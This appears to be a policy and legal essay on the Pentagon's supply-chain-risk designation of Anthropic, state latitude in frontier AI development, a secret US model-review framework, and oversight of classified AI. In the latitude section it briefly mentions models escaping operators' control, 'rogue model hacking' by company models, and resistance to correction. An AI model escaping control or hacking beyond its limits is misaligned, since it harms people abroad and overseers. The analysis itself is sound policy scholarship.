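The different wording of the two statutes explains much of the disagreement over whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk. An American company that argues openly about its contract does not fit the 2010 law's term "adversary" well, but it is certainly a "person", the term in the 2018 law. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the best case for the government. The institute, which filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side when the D.C. Circuit heard the case, argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A judge could accept this argument under the 2018 law and reject it under the 2010 law while showing the government the same deference in both cases.

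Even so, the 2018 wording did not require the majority's result. "Otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions in a list, and courts often interpret a general term in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. On the majority's reading, a supplier could qualify as a risk because its product refuses some requests, as nearly every commercial AI model does. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns of uncertainty for contractors generally in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

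The courts were also reviewing measures of very different breadth. Keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain looks like a purchasing decision. Lin was also reviewing a government-wide ban and an order that, read literally, would have stopped a company that made army boots from using Claude in its accounts department, and those measures look much more like punishment.

This does not fully account for the split on free speech, because both courts had to decide why the Pentagon acted against the same company in the same week. Anthropic would probably have avoided the whole affair by signing, which suggests the Pentagon was responding to its refusal. But Michael also listed the company's behaviour in the press among his reasons, which suggests it was responding to speech. The judges also defined the protected speech differently. Katsas asked about Anthropic's support for regulating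 AI, which the Pentagon had known about for years. Lin asked about its public criticism of the Pentagon's demands, which had come only days before the designation.

Lin and Katsas also viewed the same incidents differently. Katsas said the dispute over a live operation left the Pentagon uncertain. Lin traced that dispute to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. One of the refusals Katsas mentioned was probably a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

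Lin gave less weight to evidence that helps the Pentagon. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer to make exceptions, which it was, but a commander could reasonably worry about having to phone a supplier during an operation.

The D.C. Circuit had ruled against the government on notice five weeks earlier, holding in *Hesai* that the Pentagon should have given a company its unclassified reasons and a chance to reply before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision and saw no principled difference between the cases. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon delay notice in urgent cases, and the war was three days old when Hegseth signed. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and was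 still trying to reach a deal. Anthropic (2026) stated in its D.C. Circuit brief that it received the full determination only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

If the courts had swapped statutes, the Washington majority would have struggled with the word "adversary", but Lin would probably still have ruled for Anthropic on retaliation and notice. This suggests that differences between the statutes explain much of the split over supply chain risk, while differences in deference explain most of the split over the Constitution.

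The majority's most convincing point is that an army should not have to depend on a model trained to follow a supplier's values. But that is a reason to stop buying the model, which the Pentagon could have done without declaring the supplier a security risk. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work. Lin replied that the rules on barred companies already cover subcontractors. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may well include the standard version of Claude. The Pentagon could still have written a ban on Claude into its own contracts.

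### Three precedents that point in different directions

The Supreme Court has never said which standard of review applies when an agency cites national security and the record suggests another motive. Its strongest statement of deference is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had refused a security clearance to a labourer at a submarine base, and the Court held that an employment appeals board could not reassess that decision. It said judges are reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress has provided otherwise for supply chain risk, at least in part. It set conditions and, in the 2018 law, named the court that would check them.

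*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) concerned limits on entry to the United States for people from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. As a candidate, Trump had called for a ban on Muslims. The Court upheld the policy after asking only whether it was plausibly related to the government's stated security aim. Trade panels apply roughly the same light test to a measure once they have found an emergency.

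A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court examined an official's reasons more closely. The commerce secretary said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Court compared that reason with the record, found it "contrived", and would not let the decision stand. Lin relied on this case when she found that the Pentagon's rationale appeared to be a pretext.

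Anger from officials is not enough to prove pretext. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court in San Francisco, rejected a federal employees' union's retaliation claim against an executive order that had a legitimate basis in national security. Lin distinguished that case because the hostile remarks in it were in a sheet of talking points, whereas Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the orders themselves.

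### Deference for operations, scrutiny for punishment

Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, published after Lin's first ruling but before either final decision, proposes a way to reconcile the precedents. A court would first ask whether the government had made an operational choice or imposed a legal sanction, then whether the security reason fits the consequence and whether the record supports that reason. The court would defer substantially to a decision not to run Claude on military systems, but would apply the scrutiny used in the census case to a government-wide ban or a blacklist.

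The main objection to pretext review is that judges cannot tell a pretext from a real security judgment. Predictions about threats depend on intelligence and experience that courts lack, and the Supreme Court in *Egan* cautioned judges against second-guessing them for that reason. In his dissent in the census case, Justice Clarence Thomas objected more broadly that political opponents can always accuse an administration of bad faith, so pretext review could draw courts into every dispute.

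Just Security replies that judges routinely compare a stated reason with the record, and that doing so does not require them to assess the threat. Lin's ruling supports this fairly well. She had to decide only whether officials had behaved as if they feared AI sabotage, not how dangerous it is. Judges have made such comparisons even in disputes over security clearances, the subject of *Egan*. One ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that the government had retaliated against him for his work.

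Her case was unusually easy, though, because the government filed its entire record in public and the president and the secretary of war had announced their motives on social media. A more careful official would say nothing, classify the memorandum and wait six weeks before signing. Judges reviewing for pretext would catch far fewer cases like that unless they could see the secret file.

The designation that survived is the hardest to classify as either an operational decision or a sanction. The Section 4713 exclusion is operational in that it removes a tool from military systems, but it also officially labels an American company a security risk, which hurts it with other customers. Just Security treats the label as a sanction when it puts pressure on third parties. The Washington majority treated the exclusion as a judgment about the Pentagon's own systems. A court could uphold the removal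 of Claude but require proof for the label, except that the statute allows the government to use the exclusion power only if it finds a risk.

Another proposal would bring the European Court of Human Rights' "margin of appreciation" into American law. Following that court's surveillance cases, judges would give the Pentagon wide discretion in deciding whether to use Claude, and less in deciding how to exclude Anthropic. They would at least have to explain how much they were deferring and why.

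The margin of appreciation would not transfer easily to American courts. The Strasbourg judges told Britain in *A and Others* that the margin is not meant for national courts reviewing their own governments, and American courts have no obvious equivalent of the European consensus that narrows it. American law also already balances competing interests. On due process, Lin weighed Anthropic's interest, the risk of error and the government's need for speed, as a 1976 precedent requires. A margin of appreciation might have made the two rulings easier to compare, but it would not have helped the judges determine why Hegseth acted.

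### What is still open

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling in San Francisco also make rehearing more likely than usual.

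No settlement appears to have been reported. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin rejected the wider ban and the order for contractors to cut all ties with the company.

Neither court decided whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons, whether the mass surveillance that Anthropic feared would be lawful, or whether the government could have forced the company to supply a model without limits. The rulings also do not settle the legality of the June order, which used export control law to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

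The rulings also do not decide whether an AI safety law can bind the military. The two limits came from a supplier's contract, and both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose a different supplier. If Congress enacted the same limits, the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing suppliers, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer cover the uses Congress had banned.

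## How much latitude should states have in developing frontier AI?

A government might want latitude to do any of three things with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It might build such models itself, in a state laboratory or through a contractor. Its army and intelligence services might use models that companies built for the general market. Or it might control private developers in the name of security, for instance by delaying a release or deciding who gets access. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the second of these, and the June directive on Fable 5 is an example of the third.

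Latitude means freedom to decide without having to persuade an outsider that the decision was right. A state can deserve a lot of it for one activity and very little for another. A military officer probably knows better than a judge whether a model is useful in battle, but that does not qualify the officer to decide whether a training run is safe or which start-up may sell its model to hospitals.

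Private companies train nearly all of today's leading models, so state development is still mostly a prospect, though a serious one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. No court appears to have ruled on how much freedom a government would have to run such a programme.

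### Reasons for wide latitude

Expertise has strongly shaped American policy. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. The NSA has broken into foreign networks for decades and can compare a model with tools that nobody outside the agency has seen. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes the best case for building on this. It argues that any workable mandatory regime would need a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

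This expertise is real but narrow, because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The NSA cannot judge from its experience of hacking whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or resist its operators' attempts to correct it. Many specialists in the latter problem work for the companies. Even on hacking, the Fable 5 episode is not reassuring, since Anthropic found that weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities.

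The Pentagon's argument from democratic responsibility for defence is strong against a software supplier that wants a veto but weak against a legislature, which has at least as good a claim to democratic authority as a ministry. Nor does the argument justify keeping the rules themselves secret, because voters cannot hold a minister responsible for rules they have never seen. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, objects on democratic grounds that the president took control of model releases "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress".

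The White House's June memorandum also calls for speed, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). How much latitude urgency justifies depends on the activity. When researchers discover that a public model will write attack code, officials may have hours to respond. A frontier training run takes months, and buying chips and finding electricity takes months before that, so a ministry's claim that it had no time for a risk assessment is hard to believe. When time is short, a government can act first and explain within days.

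States also face rivals who will not wait. Afsah's point that states in a competitive system cannot ignore AI is correct but incomplete, and the congressional commission naturally concluded from it that the country should start a national AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against this in March 2025. They expect a visible national project to build superhuman AI to provoke rivals into sabotage or worse, which would leave the country that started it less safe.

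Competition with other states gives a government a decent reason to build frontier AI, but a much weaker reason to skip testing it. A model is no advantage if a rival can steal its weights or its operators cannot control it. Every government can also cite competition, so an American official who accepts it as a reason for no outside checks at home has little basis for objecting when Beijing claims the same freedom.

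### Reasons against it

A government's democratic accountability does not extend to people in other countries. If a defence ministry's model escapes its operators' control and damages hospital networks abroad, the patients there had no vote on the ministry's precautions. The Center for American Progress points to numerous recent cases of "rogue model hacking". Those cases involved companies' models, so they are evidence that AI can act outside its intended limits, but not that states are careless with it.

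AI safety researchers worry most about harm that can't be undone. Governments usually learn from accidents. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, for example, Congress took two years to create a federal aviation agency. Learning this way only works if people can recover from the first accident. Nobody can recall stolen model weights once copies are circulating, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists loss of control among the risks of frontier AI.

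How likely such a loss is remains disputed, and ministers can fairly reply that falling behind a hostile power might also be irreversible. That is a reasonable argument against banning state development, but a much weaker one against requiring an independent check before a risky step, because a two-week delay will rarely decide a contest between countries.

Another objection is that a carve-out for classified work could leave the most capable systems with the least scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". For now, the problem lies more in special versions of public models than in secret models that outperform public ones. For example, a ministry might have a version that was trained on classified data and no longer refuses dangerous requests.

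Critics of the EU AI Act fear that governments will relabel civilian work as national security work. Developers could be tempted to do the same, especially as civilian law gets stricter. Public evidence that any frontier developer has done this is lacking, but an outsider would have trouble disproving the label because the same model weights can be used to write payroll software and plan a raid.

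The arguments for latitude mostly concern whether a state should have a capability, while most of the arguments against it concern how carefully the state handles that capability, so both can be right.

### What due diligence requires

Under the international law duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent activities under its control from seriously harming others. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. A state that takes every reasonable precaution has met the duty, even if the harm still happens.

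In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the ICJ held unanimously that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, obliges them to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It called the standard for meeting this duty "stringent". What a state owes depends on the available science, international standards and its own means, so a rich country with advanced technology owes more than a poor one. States must assess risks beforehand, take precautions even where the science is uncertain, regulate private companies, and notify and consult other states where their plans could do them significant harm. The Court did not accept that a state may set whatever national target it likes under the Paris Agreement.

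For a government that builds frontier AI, those elements raise fairly concrete questions about whether the ministry tested what its model could do before connecting it to anything, whether it protected the weights as well as it protects other dangerous technology, and who read any warnings from its own engineers. A country with the world's best laboratories would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risks.

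No court has applied the due diligence duty to AI, and the climate opinion is not binding and rests largely on environmental law. The Corfu Channel principle is broader, but governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace, the closest field to AI. The Netherlands says it does, while Britain has said that state practice has not yet established a specific rule. A victim state would also find it hard to trace the harm to a particular model and show what a secretive ministry knew.

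In 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on what states owe people, rather than other states. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary from a digital rights project, the report covers AI in national security and the military as well as welfare, policing and border control. The office asks states to carry out human rights due diligence throughout a system's life by identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for risks. It recommends impact assessments, independent audits, monitoring in real use, public registries and a right to contest decisions. The office says states should not deploy a system if they cannot effectively mitigate its risks. It also lists military applications among the areas where precaution may require stronger limits.

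The recommendations are not binding, and some are poorly suited to secret work. An intelligence service cannot list every tool in a public registry, but it can write an impact assessment and stop using a system that fails one, so secrecy is an objection only to the recommendations on publishing. The report also says states are responsible for what they buy. CADE is concerned that procurement rules may contain no binding human rights standards, and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause moves procurement further from such standards.

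In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025), Yuval Shany, then a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, is more doubtful about what human rights law can do at present. He accepts that rights such as privacy and equality already apply, but finds that the law lacks AI-specific norms detailed enough to guide anyone, and that enforcement built around individual victims is largely ineffective when harms are dispersed and hidden. A secret frontier programme would be an extreme example, because the people at risk could be anybody and would not know it.

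### Two patterns of latitude

The European Court of Human Rights gives states latitude in opposite ways on climate change and surveillance. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about the heatwaves that endanger them. The Court gave states little latitude over the aim of fighting climate change, because the threat is grave and governments broadly agree on the goal, but wide latitude over the means, such as whether to tax fuel or subsidise insulation. Switzerland still lost, by sixteen votes to one, because it had not set a carbon budget or equivalent limit on its emissions and had missed its own earlier target.

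In *Big Brother Watch*, by contrast, the court gave states wide latitude to decide whether to run bulk interception, but less in how they ran it.

| Question | Climate | Surveillance | Proposed rule for state-built frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the state give up the aim of protecting people from the danger? | Little room | Little room: abuse must be prevented | Little room |
| May it decide whether to run the activity? | Wide room over which emissions to cut | Wide room | Wide room |
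| May it choose its own safeguards? | Wide room over means | Narrow room | Narrow room |

The surveillance pattern fits frontier AI better, mainly because AI safety can't be measured as a single total. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever its source, so a court can let the government choose its policies and check total emissions. If a ministry may choose its own AI safeguards and nobody can measure the remaining danger, a court has nothing left to review. As with interception, the safeguards are the part that an outsider can check.

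Unlike surveillance law, the climate cases address the interests of people far away who have no connection with the programme. A government may decide that it needs a frontier model, but it should not be able to decide that it has no responsibility for the risk to everyone else.

Both analogies are imperfect. States spent thirty years negotiating climate goals but have no comparable agreement on AI. Emissions build up gradually from millions of sources, so one country's failure in one year is rarely decisive, whereas one bad decision about one model could be. Surveillance law relies heavily on independent review afterwards, and a tribunal can order an agency to delete what it should not have collected. Such review is little use if a model has already escaped, so the checks on a state's frontier model need to come earlier than in surveillance law, mostly before training and before first use.

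The European Court also has limited reach. On the day it decided the Swiss case, it rejected a claim by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over those countries' emissions, because the six were outside their jurisdiction. The court would probably reject a claim by someone in Lisbon who feared a French military AI model for the same reason.

### The unpublished American framework

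The United States now controls frontier developers under rules that the public cannot read, though the June order outlines them. A developer can ask the government whether a model in progress is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides using a classified benchmark. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The order describes the process as voluntary, states that it authorises no mandatory licence, and creates no legally enforceable rights.

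The 30 days run before a model's release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners. It also does little about models that nobody plans to release, including any an agency builds for itself, because a review tied to a release date never begins for them.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. More than 25 organisations from left and right asked for its release in September. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed it to selected technology companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. Democrats in Congress were still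 pressing for answers in October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions*, and it appears not to have been released by early December.

| Question | Public | Secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a cyber threshold that the NSA director applies | The threshold, and which models exceed it |
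| How long can a release wait? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Any limit after that |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by the developer and the government | How they choose |
| Who has read the framework? | Selected technology companies | The full list |
| May developers share models with foreign governments? | The order does not address it | Whether the framework forbids it |

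Without the framework, an outsider cannot tell whether the government treats two companies alike. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress piece, imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that nobody could see it if it did.

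The content of any conditions is also hidden. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety and extend to what a model may say. Outsiders also cannot judge the quality of the testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the testing could miss a danger: a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Only the first might be visible to outsiders.

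Whether the system is voluntary is disputed. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and Conner, from the left, agrees. Their evidence is good but comes from a single month. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the controls that took Fable 5 offline. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive called "bad news". On 8 July, according to an Axios report that Conner quotes, the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch.

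No one has shown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose a product overnight, so it did not need a written threat to feel pressure to comply. The legal basis is also weak. Just Security points out that the government could not lawfully impose a permit scheme without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. When a company complies with a request, no court gets the chance to rule on whether the government could have required it.

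The best defence of the secrecy is that developers could train for a published test and adversaries could learn from it what the NSA can detect. That is a reason to classify the benchmark, which the order does, but the order does not require the framework to be secret.

The White House has since moved towards outside checks on the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors may learn a good deal about the companies' models, but they will not audit how the government decides which models to hold back.

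### What the pending bills would change

Three bills in Congress would replace this arrangement with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

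Hashim and colleagues describe these as duties for companies and mention none for a model that an agency builds itself. The earlier July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". A government laboratory that trains a model for its own classified use is arguably not engaged in commerce, so the bill might not reach it even without an express carve-out. A contractor that sells a model to the Pentagon has a much weaker claim to fall outside the bill. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version would let developers redact their public reports for national security, but large developers would still have to report catastrophic risks to the government, including risks from internal use.

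MONITOR's approval requirement would do little about a classified model, which is never released to the public. SAFE is better suited because its tests come before internal use. It could cover a contractor's secret model, and evaluators with security clearances could do the testing. Enforcement would be awkward, though, because the regulator and the body it would find hardest to regulate would be in different departments under the same president.

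Passing any of the three bills without addressing this point would be a mistake. Limits on capability growth would be expensive for companies, which might then see defence contracts as a way around them. A legislature that wants to exempt classified development should say so in the law, define such development by its exclusive purpose, and name who will check it instead. Otherwise, the first dispute over what counts as classified development will take place in private between a regulator and a defence ministry.

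### A classified training run

A defence ministry should have wide latitude over whether to train a frontier model in a guarded data centre without telling anyone outside the government. The decision depends on threats, budgets and alliances, which are matters for ministers and parliament, and a court has no good way to second-guess it. The ministry can also keep the model's design and abilities secret.

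States should have very little latitude over precautions when they develop frontier AI. A ministry building a model has months to assess the risks in writing, secure the weights and have someone outside the project read the results, so urgency does not justify skipping these steps. The amount of care should rise with the model's capability. A model no stronger than those already on sale adds a modest risk, while one that exceeds everything else in the world exposes people in every country to a danger they have not been warned about, as the sailors in the Corfu Channel were in 1946. Governments tend to claim the most deference for their most sensitive projects, but when those projects are frontier models, they should receive the least deference on safety.

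Notifying other countries is the hardest part of due diligence to apply here, since no ministry will announce its secret model to rivals. Nuclear law has a workable compromise. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states agreed by treaty to notify one another of accidents at civilian or military reactors that could spread radiation across borders, though notification remains voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI would let a state keep its project secret but require it to warn other countries if the model got out.

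### A refusal of outside safety testing

Now suppose the ministry refuses to let anyone outside test the finished model. Its expertise is a weaker reason to defer to it here than on the decision to build, because finding dangerous behaviour in a model is a specialist skill and many of the specialists work elsewhere. People who built a system are also poor judges of what they have overlooked.

The ministry may have a sound reason for rejecting a particular tester, such as a foreign institute or a company that competes with its contractor. It may also want to keep certain capabilities secret from anyone without a clearance. These reasons affect who does the testing and what they may publish. Refusing all outside testing needs a better explanation, and would be odd for a government that has just asked its leading AI companies to accept outside auditors.

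A government can also refuse to let other countries examine a model it did not build. If Washington told an American company not to share a new model with Britain's AI Security Institute, British officials would have to decide whether hospitals and banks could use a system that no one in Britain had examined. Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open. The United States would have a fair claim to latitude over a version built for its own forces, but a weak claim over a product on general sale in Britain, because the US government does not answer to the people at risk there.

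### A secret licensing rule

A licensing rule that developers cannot read deserves the least latitude of the three. It restricts private companies and their customers rather than the state's own operations, so the argument that states deserve deference because they are responsible for defence hardly applies. A plausibility test like the one trade panels use would reject almost no such rules, because nearly any restriction on a powerful model has some connection with security.

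The harm also extends beyond the companies involved. AEI, a conservative think tank, objects to government licensing in general because it can end up protecting incumbents. Secrecy makes this more likely, because a start-up has to guess at rules that a large company has seen and can plan around.

A government can still act when a company releases something dangerous. Despite his criticism, Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. He would subject that power to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also recommends legislation, because a later president can undo an executive measure as easily as this one made it.

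Much of the rule could be public without helping an adversary. Officials can publish who decides, how long a review may last, what kinds of danger count, how they choose trusted partners and where a company can appeal. They can keep the test questions and the exact threshold classified. If a company fails, they can tell it enough about why to let it fix the problem or contest the finding.

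## How can security uses be overseen without exposing secrets?

An agency can test a security AI system, write down the results and show them to a judge with a security clearance without publishing anything. Governments say that such systems have to stay outside general laws because compliance would reveal secrets, but this justifies a full exclusion only if no trusted outsider could check the systems safely. Several countries have let cleared outsiders examine secret work for decades, with mixed results.

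### The double black box

AI makes this kind of checking harder. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former lawyer at the White House's National Security Council, calls the problem a "double black box". The outer box is state secrecy, and the inner one is the AI system, whose designers often cannot explain a particular result. In a podcast interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she adds that secrecy also limits what officials can see, because clearance for a nuclear case does not let a government lawyer see a counter-terrorism programme.

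Members of Congress may never learn that an AI tool helped write an intelligence report or contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes a similar problem for government lawyers, who struggle to trace a system's training data, especially when a contractor trained the system. Deeks expects little from the courts, which see few of these cases.

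Lawyers also lose influence when engineers turn a legal rule into software, because a lawyer who approves the rule has not necessarily approved the program. Deeks cites an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote code to enforce a speed limit using real driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, partly because the programmers had to decide things like whether three seconds of speeding counted.

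Deeks's main remedy is a statute modelled on the American rules for covert action. It would require the president to personally approve the riskiest uses of AI, on advice from several agencies and their lawyers, and to notify Congress of them. The statute would also ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint congressional committee on AI. For oversight outside Congress, she suggests an expert board with access to secrets, more openness from agencies about how they test systems, and pressure from allies who share intelligence and want to know how American systems work.

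Patel doubts that the covert action model fits AI. A covert operation is a single event that a president can approve, while an AI system may run all day in the background of a military headquarters. Congress would have to decide which of the system's outputs to hear about, and members may lack the expertise to understand them. These are good objections to notifying Congress of individual decisions, but weaker objections to approving a system before its first use and again when it changes.

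The inner box, the opacity of the model itself, also leaves room for oversight. A reviewer who cannot find out why a model flagged someone can still measure how often it flags the wrong people, and Deeks notes that Congress could cut off funds for a system until its accuracy improved. But to measure this, the reviewer has to get through the outer box, the government secrecy around the system.

### Closed hearings and special advocates

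British courts can hear secret evidence without showing it to the person suing the government. A minister or another party first asks the court to declare that it may use a closed procedure. If the court agrees, a special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, reads the secret material, argues for disclosing more of it, and challenges the rest in a closed hearing. After reading the material, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the person suing without permission. The judge then usually writes an open judgment and a closed one.

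Britain first used special advocates in deportation cases after *Chahal*, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed hearings to ordinary civil claims. Before the Act, a successful claim of secrecy removed the evidence from the case, so neither side could use it. In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley concluded that nearly all the cases with closed hearings would otherwise have collapsed or settled, because the government could not have presented its evidence.

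Letting courts consider secret evidence in closed proceedings sometimes helps the challenger. The Campaign Against Arms Trade won a Court of Appeal challenge to British licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Courts normally presume that officials acted properly, and Ouseley found that the campaign succeeded because closed material rebutted this presumption. Excluding the case from court review to protect the secrets would also have shielded an unlawful decision.

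Closed hearings are still fairly rare. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 13 applications and 16 declarations in the year to June 2025, with some of the declarations made on older applications. No court revoked a declaration that year, and according to Ouseley, none had done so by the time of his review.

The system depends on a small group of barristers called special advocates. In April 2024, 25 of them, a majority, told the attorney general that they would accept no new appointments until the government fixed the defects Ouseley had identified, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). They lacked support staff and facilities, above all in Northern Ireland, and their pay scale dated from 2001. The government published its response to Ouseley the following month. It did not satisfy Angus McCullough, one of the most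 experienced advocates, who wrote in *Washed-up* (McCullough, 2024) that he would return only once the government had carried out the recommendations. There appear to be no reports that the boycott has ended.

The ministry has adopted at least one of Ouseley's proposals, a public list of cases. But it did not publish the figures for the year to June 2025 until June 2026, and Ouseley had thought even a six-month delay might be too long.

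AI would make the advocates' work harder, because a barrister who can cross-examine an intelligence officer about an informant would need the help of an engineer with the same clearance to challenge a model's error rate.

### The double lock

Most people under surveillance by an intelligence service never go to court, because they never find out. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's "double lock" normally requires two approvals before intrusive surveillance starts. A minister decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, then reviews the decision, and the warrant cannot take effect without the commissioner's approval. In an emergency, surveillance can begin before this review, but the commissioner must decide within three working days.

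The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) publishes how often the judges refuse approval. The table uses figures from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

| Type of request in 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted hacking of devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Bulk interception | 27 | 0 |
| Bulk datasets about people | 159 | 1 |
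| Keeping lawyer-client material | 144 | 3 |

The judges refused only those 13 of the about 7,200 requests they could refuse, or roughly one in 550. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the applications were careful or the judges lenient. The judges also asked for more information in 93 cases, and applicants revised some requests as a result, which suggests that the judges read them critically.

Canada has a similar check, with a similar record. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that the country's Intelligence Commissioner reviewed 14 ministerial authorisations for intelligence activities in 2025, approving 13 and partly approving one. He says his published decisions create a public record of his concerns and how the agencies deal with them, which is more informative than the number of approvals alone.

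In 2024 IPCO defined which uses of AI it would inspect. They include AI that helps officials apply for surveillance powers, carry out surveillance or analyse the results, even if the AI is just a feature of ordinary office software. A panel of technical experts advises the judges and has joined inspections at MI5 and GCHQ.

The double lock applies to the warrant rather than the model, so a judge can approve an interception without asking whether the software that reads the messages is accurate. IPCO oversees the use of investigatory powers, so it would not normally review an army's tool for finding targets in satellite images.

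### Tribunals and inspectors general

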